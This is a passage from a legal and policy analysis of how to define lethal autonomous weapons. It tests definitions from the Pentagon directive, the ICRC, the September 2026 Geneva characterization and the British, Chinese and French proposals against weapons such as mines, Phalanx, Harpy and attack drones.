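Whether an anti-vehicle mine is autonomous depends on whether it "selects" the vehicle that sets it off. Sari argues that it does not in the ordinary sense of the word, because mines typically apply no discriminating criteria and make no comparative choice. They react to whatever sets them off, whereas Harpy actively searches for targets. In a looser sense, a weapon selects a target whenever its sensors determine which object it hits, so a mine does too.

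The contrast with Harpy is less sharp than Sari suggests. A mine fuze that responds only to loads within a certain range, or only to a vehicle's magnetic field, applies a criterion, however crude. A Harpy that dives on the first suitable radar has compared that radar only with a stored profile, not with other radars. The remaining difference is that Harpy moves around searching for a target while the mine waits for one, but this does not show that only Harpy chooses its target.

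Mines also play little part in this debate because the CCW already has a protocol on them, which the American working paper calls a sound legal framework. The original version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded mines by name. This is weak evidence that its drafters thought the definition would otherwise cover them, because the same list excluded unguided munitions, which hardly anyone would call autonomous.

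If states adopted the looser reading, mines would come under two sets of rules unless the new rules exempted them. Under the ordinary reading, mines would need no exemption, but someone would have to decide how a "smart" mine that classifies vehicles before exploding differs from a Harpy, other than by being on the ground.

### The drone that has lost its link

In the war in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, some small attack drones use software to complete the approach after the pilot marks a target on live video. The pilot selects the target, even though the drone may seem autonomous once the link is lost.

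Under the directive, the weapon has not selected the target, because the pilot selected an individual target beforehand. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to guide itself to a target that an operator has selected. Sari's analysis leads to the same conclusion, since recognising a target that a human has already chosen is not a choice between alternatives.

The ICRC's explanation from 2015 is harder to apply. The drone has to detect and track the marked vehicle, and both activities are on the ICRC's list. If any one activity on the list counts as selecting, the drone becomes autonomous as soon as the software takes over. If the weapon must also search for the target, the drone is not autonomous. The second reading seems more sensible, because the first would make nearly every guided weapon autonomous, including most homing missiles.

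The answer can change if the drone loses sight of its target. Suppose that the pilot marks a lorry, the link fails and the lorry disappears behind a barn. What happens next depends on the software:

- It may wait for the same lorry to reappear. The pilot's selection still stands, though the software could mistake a similar lorry for the original.
- It may attack another vehicle in the same convoy. If the pilot had selected the whole convoy as a group, the drone is still semi-autonomous. If the pilot had selected only the one lorry, the machine has made a selection of its own.
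- It may look for any lorry in the area. Now the machine is selecting on every account discussed here except the most demanding ones, which require understanding.

Someone watching the attack might be unable to tell these cases apart, because even a video of the impact would not show what the pilot had marked or what the software was allowed to do.

A semi-autonomous drone that drifts to the wrong lorry by mistake does not become autonomous under the directive, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" attack. Such a weapon may therefore hit the wrong thing quite often and still be classed as semi-autonomous. The directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

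The pilot might also lose the link before marking anything. If the drone then finds a vehicle by itself, the directive's clause on locking on after launch becomes relevant. The pilot could still claim to have selected the target if they had seen one group of tanks and sent the drone to a place where only those tanks were likely to be, but not if they had sent it towards a road that many vehicles use.

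### Software that proposes targets

Some software does a good deal of the work of selecting targets but does not engage them. Project Maven, a US military program, uses AI to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images. Habsora, an Israeli system, reportedly combines different kinds of intelligence to suggest targets to analysts, for example by checking that a suspicious telephone number is at a particular address.

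Sari classes systems such as Habsora as decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, because at least one human decision separates their output from any use of force. They therefore fall outside the definition because they do not "engage" targets. If "select" covers the whole targeting process, Habsora arguably does more selecting than Harpy, because it helps to find and propose targets, whereas Harpy only matches what it detects against a class chosen by humans.

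A definition that required autonomy in either selecting or engaging a target, instead of both, could cover this software. This is partly why states have disagreed in Geneva over whether to join the two verbs with "and" or "or". Including the software would apply rules written for weapons to tools that only produce information. If it is excluded, any safeguards on its use have to come from elsewhere, such as the general law on attacks.

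The ambiguity of "select" also affects official assurances. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quoted a Pentagon official saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may well be true if selecting means giving final approval, but it is more doubtful if selecting includes producing the list from which a commander chooses.

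Human approval can also become a formality. Sari acknowledges that some automated processes leave the operator with little to do except confirm. The same can happen inside a weapon. The directive's definition depends on who has the authority to choose, so Patriot's semi-automatic mode counts as semi-autonomous because the operator keeps the decision to fire. It would still count as semi-autonomous if the operator accepted every target the computer recommended without exercising any judgment.

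Sari, like Scharre and Horowitz, counts sensors, computers and communications links as part of the weapon system. Software can therefore become part of an autonomous weapon system without any change to its code, for example when an army connects its targeting software to a launcher and removes the step at which a human approves each attack.

According to the same Bloomberg report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, but it also envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the AI picked out a target and initiated an attack on it, such a system would fit the directive's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

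### The objection about old weapons

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the familiar point that the functional definition covers mundane platforms that have existed for decades. A careful reading of "select" answers part of this objection, because it excludes homing weapons when a human has chosen the specific target. It should exclude even the Zaunkönig, a wartime torpedo that steered towards propeller noise, provided that its crew fired it at a particular ship or convoy. But Phalanx still fits the definition, because its crew do not pick out the missile it shoots down.

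Britain tried another solution in 2018. It argued that a system like Phalanx detects targets using parameters set by humans but cannot detect and select them by its own reasoning. This reading excludes Phalanx, but it would probably also exclude Harpy and even the SPICE-250 in Sari's scenario, because all of them apply criteria that people have given them. The definition would then classify weapons by their intelligence rather than by the tasks they perform.

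The other reply is to accept that the definition covers old weapons but deny that this matters much. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a disarmament group's record of the Geneva talks, quotes France as wanting the description to "remain wide reaching". Several delegations added that including a weapon would not prohibit it, since a separate part of the text would deal with prohibitions. Stop Killer Robots (2025) likewise urged states to keep a broad description so that their work would address the dangers of growing autonomy. The American directive takes this approach, covering both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but requiring special review only for certain autonomous ones.

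This reply is convincing about prohibition, but the boundaries between categories still matter. Gubrud objected that the 2012 directive exempted all semi-autonomous weapons from certification, including those intended to kill people, in effect approving them. The exemption gives developers a reason to argue that a weapon is semi-autonomous, and the clause on locking on after launch makes this easier to argue because it relies on tactics that the user can change later.

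Rules that treat Phalanx more leniently than a bomb that searches for vehicles will also have to refer to facts outside the definition. Sari observes that automated weapons have so far mostly attacked objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. The ICRC wants limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the situations of use. A gun that defends one ship against fast incoming objects would satisfy such limits much more easily than a bomb searching a road for lorries. These limits would also help an operator anticipate what the weapon will hit, but a weapon can meet the functional definition even if nobody can anticipate that.

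## The wording states agreed in September 2026

The description that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted on 4 September 2026 is also functional. It appears in paragraph 25 of the group's final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). It covers a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. It does not cover a system when the people behind an attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets.

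States call this a "characterization" rather than a definition. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the final session, Pakistan explained that this is because the paragraph sets the scope of the group's work but does not by itself prohibit, permit or require anything.

A few hours before the adoption, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript of his statement, like the others from that week, was produced by speech-recognition software and is not an official record. He also quoted only a few phrases. It is therefore unclear from his statement whether two late additions, the words "with lethal force" and a clause on the timing of an attack, remained in the published report.

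### How the wording changed

The group worked from a "rolling text" that the Chair revised between and during sessions. The table follows the passages that states disputed most.

| Version | What the system does | When human targeting takes it outside |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | It "can" identify, select and engage a target | Apparently no such exclusion yet |
| 5 June 2026 | The same | Personnel determine the specific target or group of targets |
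| 31 August 2026 | Its components "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target "with lethal force" | Personnel determine the specific target or specific group of targets, "and the moment of engagement" |
| 4 September 2026 | It "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target | Personnel determine the specific target or specific group of targets; any timing clause is uncertain |

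The verb "identify" has a longer history than the table shows. Norway recalled that identifying a target had once been an alternative characteristic of these weapons, and that accepting it as part of a cumulative list had been a big concession. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) already had the cumulative list. Italy defended it in August 2026, arguing that a lethal autonomous weapon should be one that performs all three functions by itself.

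Each verb added to a cumulative list narrows the category. Suppose an operator marks ten vehicles as hostile, and a drone chooses two of them and attacks. The drone has selected and engaged its targets, but a human arguably identified them. The drone is therefore autonomous under "select and engage", though its owner could argue that it is not under the three-verb list. The extra verb probably makes no difference for Harpy, because a single comparison both identifies and selects the target.

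South Africa wanted the stronger wording "positively identify", to require some certainty about the target. Norway agreed that weapons should be that reliable but pointed out that "positively" would exclude less reliable weapons, which are more worrying. This is a good objection, and it also applies to some extent to "identify" alone. If a crude sensor does not count as identifying anything, the crudest weapons are the easiest to keep outside the rules.

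States also argued about how closely the parts of a weapon must be linked. The June text, which Sari quotes, referred to "functionally integrated" components. Israel feared that this would cover outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. Russia wanted to be sure that the wording covered systems whose sensors, command posts and launchers are separate units, as in a Patriot air-defence battery. The Chair's replacement, "operate together", is plainer but does not clearly resolve Israel's concern, because software that recommends targets to a commander also operates together with the weapon the commander then fires. Australia said it understood that the text was not meant to cover such software.

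### Capability, purpose and use

States proposed three ways to describe a weapon: by what it can do, by what its makers built it for, or by what happens when someone uses it.

Israel wanted to replace "can" with "designed to", arguing that design better reflects a weapon's intended use and that existing CCW protocols already define weapons this way. China proposed describing the systems as both designed to kill people and capable of doing so. India also preferred "designed to", though not as a red line. It distinguished this from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the protocol on incendiary weapons that it said had led to disputes. Under that phrase, a government can argue that a shell made to produce smoke is not an incendiary weapon even if it burns people.

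Switzerland objected that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove" and added that makers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, not specifically to kill. A test of intent to kill would cover only anti-personnel systems. The manufacturer of Phalanx, for example, could truthfully say that the system is designed to shoot down missiles, although it can also shoot down crewed aircraft.

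The Chair's draft of 31 August replaced "can" with "to", the wording Israel and Greece preferred. Britain asked for "can" to be restored, and many delegations agreed. The phrase "is capable of" seems to give them what they wanted. In den Bosch said on 4 September that this phrase governs everything after it in the sentence, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. He said the group had considered proposals to take these into account but had not adopted them.

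Capability is easier to test than intention, but it can change over time. A manufacturer may be able to give a guided bomb the ability to choose its own targets through a software update, without changing the hardware. The Chair's statement does not settle whether such a bomb "is capable of" choosing targets before the update. The sensible reading is probably that the phrase refers to the weapon's present configuration, since otherwise almost any weapon with a camera and a computer would qualify.

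### Whether "lethal" narrows the scope

The group's mandate is about *lethal* autonomous weapons, and states disagreed about whether that word restricts anything. Reaching Critical Will reported that in September 2025 the Chair tried defining it as "the capacity to cause death to a person", and clarified that a system still fits the description even if someone uses it to injure people or damage objects. The definition was later removed, but the clarification stayed as subparagraph (b).

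Russia was not satisfied and asked for the words "causing death to a person" in the main sentence, because otherwise the text would cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which Russia considered outside the mandate. Norway replied that under such wording nobody could know whether a weapon was a lethal autonomous weapon until it had been fired and its effects were known. This objection seems decisive, because a legal adviser who reviews a weapon before an army buys it needs to know at that point whether the definition covers it.

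The United States, India, Israel and South Korea preferred "with lethal force", and the Chair put these words into his draft of 31 August. In the debate that followed, recorded in another United Nations transcript, Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb in an autonomous weapon's attack but survived. It noted that the law of war protects civilians against injury as well as death and does not define lethal force. Belgium worried about systems that do not inherently kill, such as cyber weapons. Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise, and several opponents of "lethal" said they could accept it.

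Australia gave the most persuasive defence of the longer phrase, saying that it would require only that a weapon be able to use lethal force, and that subparagraph (b) would keep the weapon within the description even when nobody died. In den Bosch's remark that "is capable of" also governs "the manner of engagement" supports this reading, and may mean that "with lethal force" or something like it remained in the sentence.

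If so, the phrase excludes little. All seven test weapons carry or fire something that can kill a person, including Harpy when it hits a radar with nobody near it. The phrase would most likely exclude weapons that only disable things, such as a machine that catches small drones in a net. The group spent much of its last week on this argument, though the outcome seems to affect few existing weapons.

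### When humans have already chosen the target

Subparagraph (a), which matters more, first provides that a system stays within the description even if a human being has designed or programmed "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Programming a weapon to search for a particular model of tank therefore does not take it outside the description. The subparagraph then excludes a system when "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" have determined its specific target or specific group of targets.

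An American statement to the group, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), had already separated weapons that select targets by themselves from cases in which an operator had "expressly intended" to strike a specific target or group. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. But the exclusion was a recent addition to the rolling text, and Norway called the June version "a marked step back" partly because of it. As Norway understood it, some delegations wanted to avoid covering long-established weapons such as ships' close-in defence guns and certain missiles that need no guidance from the operator after launch.

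#### What counts as a specific group

Pakistan was concerned about the word "group". Armed forces usually describe groups of targets by their characteristics, so if "all tanks of this model" counted as a specific group, the exclusion would cancel the rule before it. The rule would then not cover a munition sent to search a wide area for a category of objects, which Pakistan regarded as the central case. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" instead, to make clear that humans must determine each target individually. Brazil, Austria and others supported this.

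The Chair refused because, if humans have determined every member individually, the word "group" is redundant and the text could just as well say "specific targets". He wanted the wording to cover a formation that a human has picked out as a whole without singling out each vehicle.

Norway tested the wording on three cases, which the United Nations transcript of 1 September records:

- The operator has determined one highly individualised target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate. The weapon is outside the description.
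- The operator has determined "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". The weapon is outside here too, although nobody has singled out each tank, because the tanks are together in space and time and so have a clear common identity.
- The operator has determined enemy combatants A, B and C, who are in different parts of the battlefield. Norway thought that this weapon was inside, because being an enemy combatant is a shared trait and does not turn scattered people into a specific group.

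It is odd that the description includes a single drone sent to attack A, B and C, since a human has chosen each of them as deliberately as the vehicle with the licence plate. If an army sent a separate drone against each person, the description would exclude all three drones. The single drone is more worrying in practice because it may decide whom to attack first and has to search a larger area. But a drone looking for A alone could also have to search a large area, and the exclusion would still apply to it.

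In den Bosch's statement of 4 September may not support Norway here. He explained a specific group as a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", gave a particular formation as an example, and did not say that its members must be close together. A government could argue that a list of three names is such a grouping. Under Israel's approach, only who determined the target matters, so A, B and C would clearly be outside.

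The Chair did give Pakistan nearly what it wanted. Pakistan had asked the record to reflect that a group defined only by its characteristics is not a specific group. The Chair said that a weapon remains within the description if it decides for itself which objects to attack from a category or class. Pakistan and the ICRC therefore got their interpretation, though not the word order they had argued for. The Chair's statement protects them less than words in the paragraph would, although the transcript shows nobody disputing it when he invited comments.

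#### Whether the time of the attack matters

Brazil also questioned the exclusion because a loitering munition might carry the description of one specific target and search for it for hours or days, while conditions changed completely. Today's fire-and-forget weapons, it said by contrast, operate only briefly, so the operator has a better idea of the circumstances in which they will strike. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

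The proposal would have made the operator's ability to foresee the attack part of the weapon's description. Brazil made this point on 1 September, when it objected to excluding a weapon merely because its target was specific, even if its operators did not know the circumstances and so could not predict them. Ireland similarly said that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less useful the longer a system operates.

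The Chair's draft used "the moment of engagement", which added a condition to the exclusion, so fewer weapons would have been excluded from the description. Israel objected for that reason. In its view, the essential question is "who determines the target to be engaged". Israel holds that once a human has chosen the target, the critical judgment has been made, and the precise moment of the strike is only a matter of carrying it out.

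Israel is right that a delay does not mean the machine chose the target. If a pilot marks a lorry and the drone reaches it two hours later, the pilot still chose that lorry. But the pilot may not know that a family has since climbed into the back. Brazil was asking what the person who chose the target could know about the attack, which Israel's answer does not address. A state could accept Israel's account of autonomy and still want strict limits on long delays, as long as they went elsewhere in the text.

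China objected that a timing condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the description. Since the First World War, it said, there have been weapons that their targets set off passively, so the operator cannot determine the exact moment in advance. China did not name mines, but they are the obvious example. Its argument does not work very well for an ordinary anti-vehicle mine, though. The soldiers who lay one have usually not determined which vehicle it will hit, so the exclusion would not apply to it even without a timing condition. If the mine falls outside the description, it must be because it does not identify and select targets. China's argument is stronger for a mine laid for one known vehicle that uses the same track every morning.

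Singapore objected to the verb "determine" because a state can decide where and when to send a weapon, but it cannot determine the weather or what the enemy does. It proposed that personnel should only have to take the *anticipated* circumstances into account. South Korea liked this, but Brazil said it defeated the purpose. Singapore was right that nobody can determine every circumstance of an attack, but under its wording almost any planner could claim to have taken the expected ones into account. Other suggestions included "circumstances of engagement" from Britain and "timing of attack" from the United States.

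The group had still not settled paragraph 25 on 3 September, when the Chair asked delegations to leave it alone while he did "some thinking", according to the United Nations transcript. The next day he explained the exclusion only in terms of who had determined the group of targets, and did not mention timing. Other parts of the report cover the anticipated effects of an attack and human judgment.

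### The seven weapons

The table applies the agreed wording to the seven test weapons, using the Chair's explanation of it and no timing condition. The results are judgements, and a government with a stake in them might dispute several.

| Weapon | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Doubtful | Nobody picks out the vehicle, but the fuze may not "identify" or "select" it |
| Unguided artillery rocket | Outside | It goes to fixed coordinates whatever is there |
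| Remotely piloted drone | Outside | The pilot identifies and selects each target |
| Phalanx | Inside | The gun finds and attacks objects that nobody has picked out |
| Patriot | Inside in automatic mode, arguable in semi-automatic mode | The battery can do everything itself, but an operator may approve each launch |
| Harpy | Inside when it hunts for a type of radar | The machine decides which radar to attack |
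| Small attack drone | Outside while it pursues what the pilot marked | The pilot has determined the specific target |

The exclusion does not remove Phalanx, a defensive gun used on ships, on the Chair's reading. The crew's settings define only a class of incoming objects, which is not enough to take a weapon outside the description. Czechia had warned against wording that automatically covered air defences working under severe time pressure, but Norway saw no harm in covering them because it thought they raised no particular concerns about human control. Subparagraph (c) allows states to modify the description later and to include or exclude types of system.

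The wording is less purely about capability than the Chair's statement suggests. A Patriot battery's automatic mode counts as a capability even if the crew never use it, as it does under the Pentagon's directive, but the exclusion depends on what personnel do in a particular attack. If an operator approves a launch at one aircraft in semi-automatic mode, the army can say that a human determined the specific target, though critics can reply that the operator only agreed to the computer's recommendation. Neither the Chair nor Israel explained whether approving a machine's proposal counts as determining a target.

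Harpy can also change category between missions without any change to the machine. It falls under the wording if its crew send it to find any radar of a certain type, but not if they send it against one particular radar that intelligence has located, at least if there is no timing condition. Brazil's worry would then be justified, because a newer version can circle for nine hours.

As under the directive, the exclusion no longer applies to the small attack drone if its software may switch to another lorry after losing the marked one.

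This dependence on the attack may be harmless or even useful in a rule on how armies use weapons, but it is a problem in a rule on developing or buying them. At that stage there has been no attack and no personnel have determined a target, so only the part about capability can apply. Taken literally, a ban on acquiring systems that match the description would cover every Harpy and every Patriot with an automatic mode, even if their owners promised to use them carefully.

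### Legal status and the Review Conference

The wording does not bind any state. In den Bosch reminded delegations during the final week that they were not making a legally binding instrument, and their mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Before the adoption, Türkiye said on the record that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and that the characterization is descriptive. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards binding rules.

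Even so, agreement was an achievement for a group that had met for nearly a decade. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed the agreement of all 128 parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) also called the characterization a positive element of the report, but complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text as a whole.

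The draft report of 3 September recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. At the conference, Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). After four in the morning on 21 November, delegates finally agreed to give the experts two more years and leave the legal status open.

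The conference settled on the word "develop" in the experts' new mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cited Swiss radio and television. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

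It is unclear from press accounts whether the conference formally endorsed paragraph 25. The experts will probably start from it anyway, since it is the only description that all the parties have accepted. Pakistan and Switzerland expected negotiators to refine it. Norway was less sure, and warned that "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change". That warning has some force because, under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state that likes the exclusion as it stands can block any attempt to narrow it.

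## Definitions that require understanding, learning or the absence of any off switch

Under the September 2026 wording, a weapon can count as autonomous even if it does not understand its orders, cannot learn and has an off switch. Britain, China and France have each proposed a stricter definition, but all three joined the consensus in Geneva. China probably did not give up its older definition by doing so.

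Taddeo and Blanchard's *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) examines these definitions alongside nine others from states and international organisations. Taddeo and Blanchard are among the sharpest critics of high thresholds, and they proposed their own definition.

### Britain: understanding what a commander wants

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual on military drones, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems in the same way as Andrew Williams. Automated systems follow predefined rules, while autonomous ones are "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". An autonomous system uses this understanding and what it perceives to choose between courses of action and bring about a desired state. A human may oversee the system, but it can operate without oversight. Its overall activity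 will be predictable, though its "individual actions may not be".

Suppose a commander orders an aircraft to keep a road open for a relief convoy. To meet this definition, the aircraft might have to hold its fire on an enemy lorry because the wreck would block the road. Staff could predict that it would guard the road, but perhaps not what it would do in any given minute. In a 2016 statement that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, Britain told the other CCW states that such a system would grasp what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why".

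The idea behind this is reasonable. British officers are trained to tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and to leave much of the method to them. A machine that could take such an order would be doing a junior officer's job, which seems a more important change than a faster gun. The ministry classed the Phalanx gun as automated rather than autonomous.

By the ministry's own account, the definition covered no existing weapons and was unlikely to cover any for many years, "if at all". The ministry promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons, and in the same manual called for "increasing automation, not autonomy". None of the seven test weapons meets the definition, so Britain could have built improved versions of all of them without breaking its promise. The campaign group Article 36 commented that such statements "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint".

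*So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the wording to 2011 and objects that it seems to require self-awareness approaching general artificial intelligence. Taddeo and Blanchard likewise thought in 2022 that machines were very unlikely to acquire such abilities. That forecast looks less certain now that language models can take instructions in ordinary language and plan the steps towards a goal. People would disagree about whether this counts as understanding intent, so a treaty that relied on the word "understanding" would let each government decide whether its own weapons qualified.

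The ministry's safeguards did not depend on the definition. It expected predictability to fall as missions and surroundings became more complex. For long missions of this kind, it wanted the legally responsible person to keep some supervision throughout, which implied a two-way data link to any armed system. This would apply even to an aircraft the manual classed as merely automated.

Britain no longer seems to hold this definition. The government's page for the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* marks the manual as withdrawn and replaced by newer air power doctrine. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023), staff look for a term first in the Concise Oxford English Dictionary, then in NATO's database and then in Britain's own list. NATO's definition of an autonomous system, which Taddeo and Blanchard say Britain adopted, does not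 require an understanding of intent but keeps a "potentially unpredictable course of action". In August 2026 Britain asked the Geneva group to describe these weapons by what they "can" do, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires understanding.

### China: five characteristics at once

In 2018 China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- Lethality: the weapon carries a sufficient payload and has the means to kill.
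- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses nearly the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China suggested states could prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, comply with humanitarian law and allow humans to suspend them at any time. Countries would regulate these according to their own circumstances.

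This was an improvement, because a weapon that could not learn apparently did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon in 2018, but under the 2022 scheme it could be an autonomous weapon that needs regulation. However, the paper proposes a ban only for weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The table applies them to three of the test weapons.

| Characteristic | Anti-vehicle mine | Harpy without an abort mode | Phalanx |
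|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control | Yes, once armed | Yes, once launched | No, the crew supervise it |
| Impossible to terminate | Largely, since somebody would have to go back and disarm it | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | Arguably, since a civilian lorry can set it off | No, it attacks only matching radars | No |
| Evolution | No | No | No |

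The mine, the oldest and simplest of the three weapons, comes closest to falling under the ban. China would presumably call it automatic rather than autonomous, but the comparison shows that only the last item on the list has much to do with advanced technology.

Harpy does not count as unacceptable, because it neither learns nor kills indiscriminately. Without an abort mode, it does not count as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The paper does not explain what should happen to a weapon that fits neither category.

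The requirement of indiscriminate effect also weakens the proposal, because the duty of distinction already makes such a weapon almost impossible for armies to use lawfully. A ban would mainly add a rule against possessing it.

China divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action. Its best argument is that a weapon may perform some of these steps by itself without causing indiscriminate harm, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defence for little humanitarian gain. China also cited the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model for prohibiting a narrow class of weapons.

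Some Chinese delegates do not accept that their definition is narrow. According to interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, they believe that rapid progress could soon lead to weapons with no human involvement. They may be right, but such a weapon would still fall outside the ban if it had an off switch or if its software stayed fixed after it left the factory.

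China's People's Liberation Army used a much broader definition in 2011. It described these weapons as using AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, and did not mention learning or an off switch. Elsa Kania notes in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CNAS, 2018) that on 13 April 2018 China's delegation called for a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, China's air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. This suggests that China did not expect its proposal to restrict its own research, though it does not prove bad faith, since a country may develop weapons it hopes nobody will use.

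China still held this position at the start of 2026. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), found the cumulative threshold unchanged through the 2025 sessions in Geneva. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated its support for a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after agreement on working characterisations and scope. China accepted the September 2026 wording, but that wording only sets the scope of the discussion, so China can agree that Harpy belongs in it and still insist that a ban cover only weapons with all five characteristics.

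### France: no link to the chain of command

France's 2016 definition, as Taddeo and Blanchard quote it, also covered weapons that "do not currently exist". Under it, a lethal autonomous weapon would be fully autonomous, with a "total absence of human supervision" and no communication or control link to the military chain of command. It would move, adapt to its environment, choose a target and fire without human intervention or approval.

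France explained more fully than Britain and China why such a weapon would learn. It argued that battlefields, and cities in particular, are too varied for programmers to anticipate every situation, and that software that applies humanitarian law in all of them is difficult to write. The weapon would therefore "most likely" have to learn. It could then select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set, so France concluded that it would be unpredictable.

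The argument is plausible for a machine that has to fight in a city, but much weaker for one that hunts radars or ships, because a fixed target profile may be enough to identify them. A Harpy without an abort mode has no link to anyone after launch, and it doesn't need to learn. France evidently did not regard it as a lethal autonomous weapon, presumably because commanders still chose what it should attack and where.

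By 2022 France distinguished fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, France, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden submitted a paper proposing to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Other lethal weapons with autonomous functions would remain lawful, subject to appropriate human control, human accountability and measures to reduce risk.

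The ban would probably still cover no weapon in service, since an officer who orders a Harpy launch is part of a chain of command. But France no longer relied on the ban alone, because the second set of rules would apply to Harpy.

France clearly no longer uses its 2016 definition to limit what states should discuss. It asked for the Geneva description to stay "wide reaching" and joined the consensus in 2026. It is less clear whether France would still support prohibiting only weapons outside any chain of command.

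### Taddeo and Blanchard's definition

The twelve definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard compared date from 2012 to 2020. Besides those of Britain, China and France, they come from Canada, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Israel's entry is barely a definition, since it consists mostly of the claim that humans, rather than weapons, always make the decisions.

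Taddeo and Blanchard identified four recurring features: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of use. But by their count, only the French and Chinese definitions stress adaptation. They seem to have included it because they think it matters, and they criticise the American and Red Cross definitions for omitting it.

They also object to the French definition, which treats autonomy as the absence of human control. A machine may be able to work without human intervention while people still supervise it, as the crew of Phalanx do, or limit where it goes.

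Their own definition combines these points. An autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent, meaning a machine or program that acts in its surroundings, and it has these properties:

- It can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent.
- It "may also" have some ability to change its own transition rules.
- Somebody deploys it to exert physical force on an object or a person.
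- It can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.

An internal state is the machine's configuration at a given moment, and a transition rule determines how it gets from one state to the next. Harpy, for example, might have the states "searching" and "diving", and a rule that it switches from searching to diving when it detects a signal matching the stored profile. Harpy changes state by itself but cannot change the rule. An adaptive version might revise what counts as a match after detecting unfamiliar radars, and then dive at a signal it would have ignored an hour earlier.

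This meaning of "learning" is exact enough to exclude retraining by engineers between flights, because another agent has then changed the weapon's rules. The distinction matters for legal reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may no longer behave as it did when lawyers examined it.

But a feature that a weapon "may" have cannot determine whether it meets the definition, and Taddeo and Blanchard accept that systems with fixed rules also qualify. The clause on transition rules usefully identifies a kind of autonomous weapon that deserves special attention, but it does not affect which weapons the definition covers.

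The word "or" between "select" and "attack" has a much larger effect. The small attack drone that homes in by itself on a vehicle its pilot has marked arguably meets the definition, because it attacks without further intervention even though the pilot selected the target. So do many homing missiles. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude mines because a mine only reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal, but otherwise their threshold seems lower than the Pentagon's. They call the definition value-neutral, and it contains no judgement about which weapons are acceptable, but a government that owned many homing missiles might not consider it neutral.

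### Tasks, abilities and expectations

As the table shows, the high-threshold definitions combine quite different kinds of features. The Dutch entry refers to a 2017 definition that covered a weapon only if its user deployed it knowing that nobody could stop the attack after launch.

| Feature | Where it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and attacking targets without a human | France, Netherlands | The machine's tasks |
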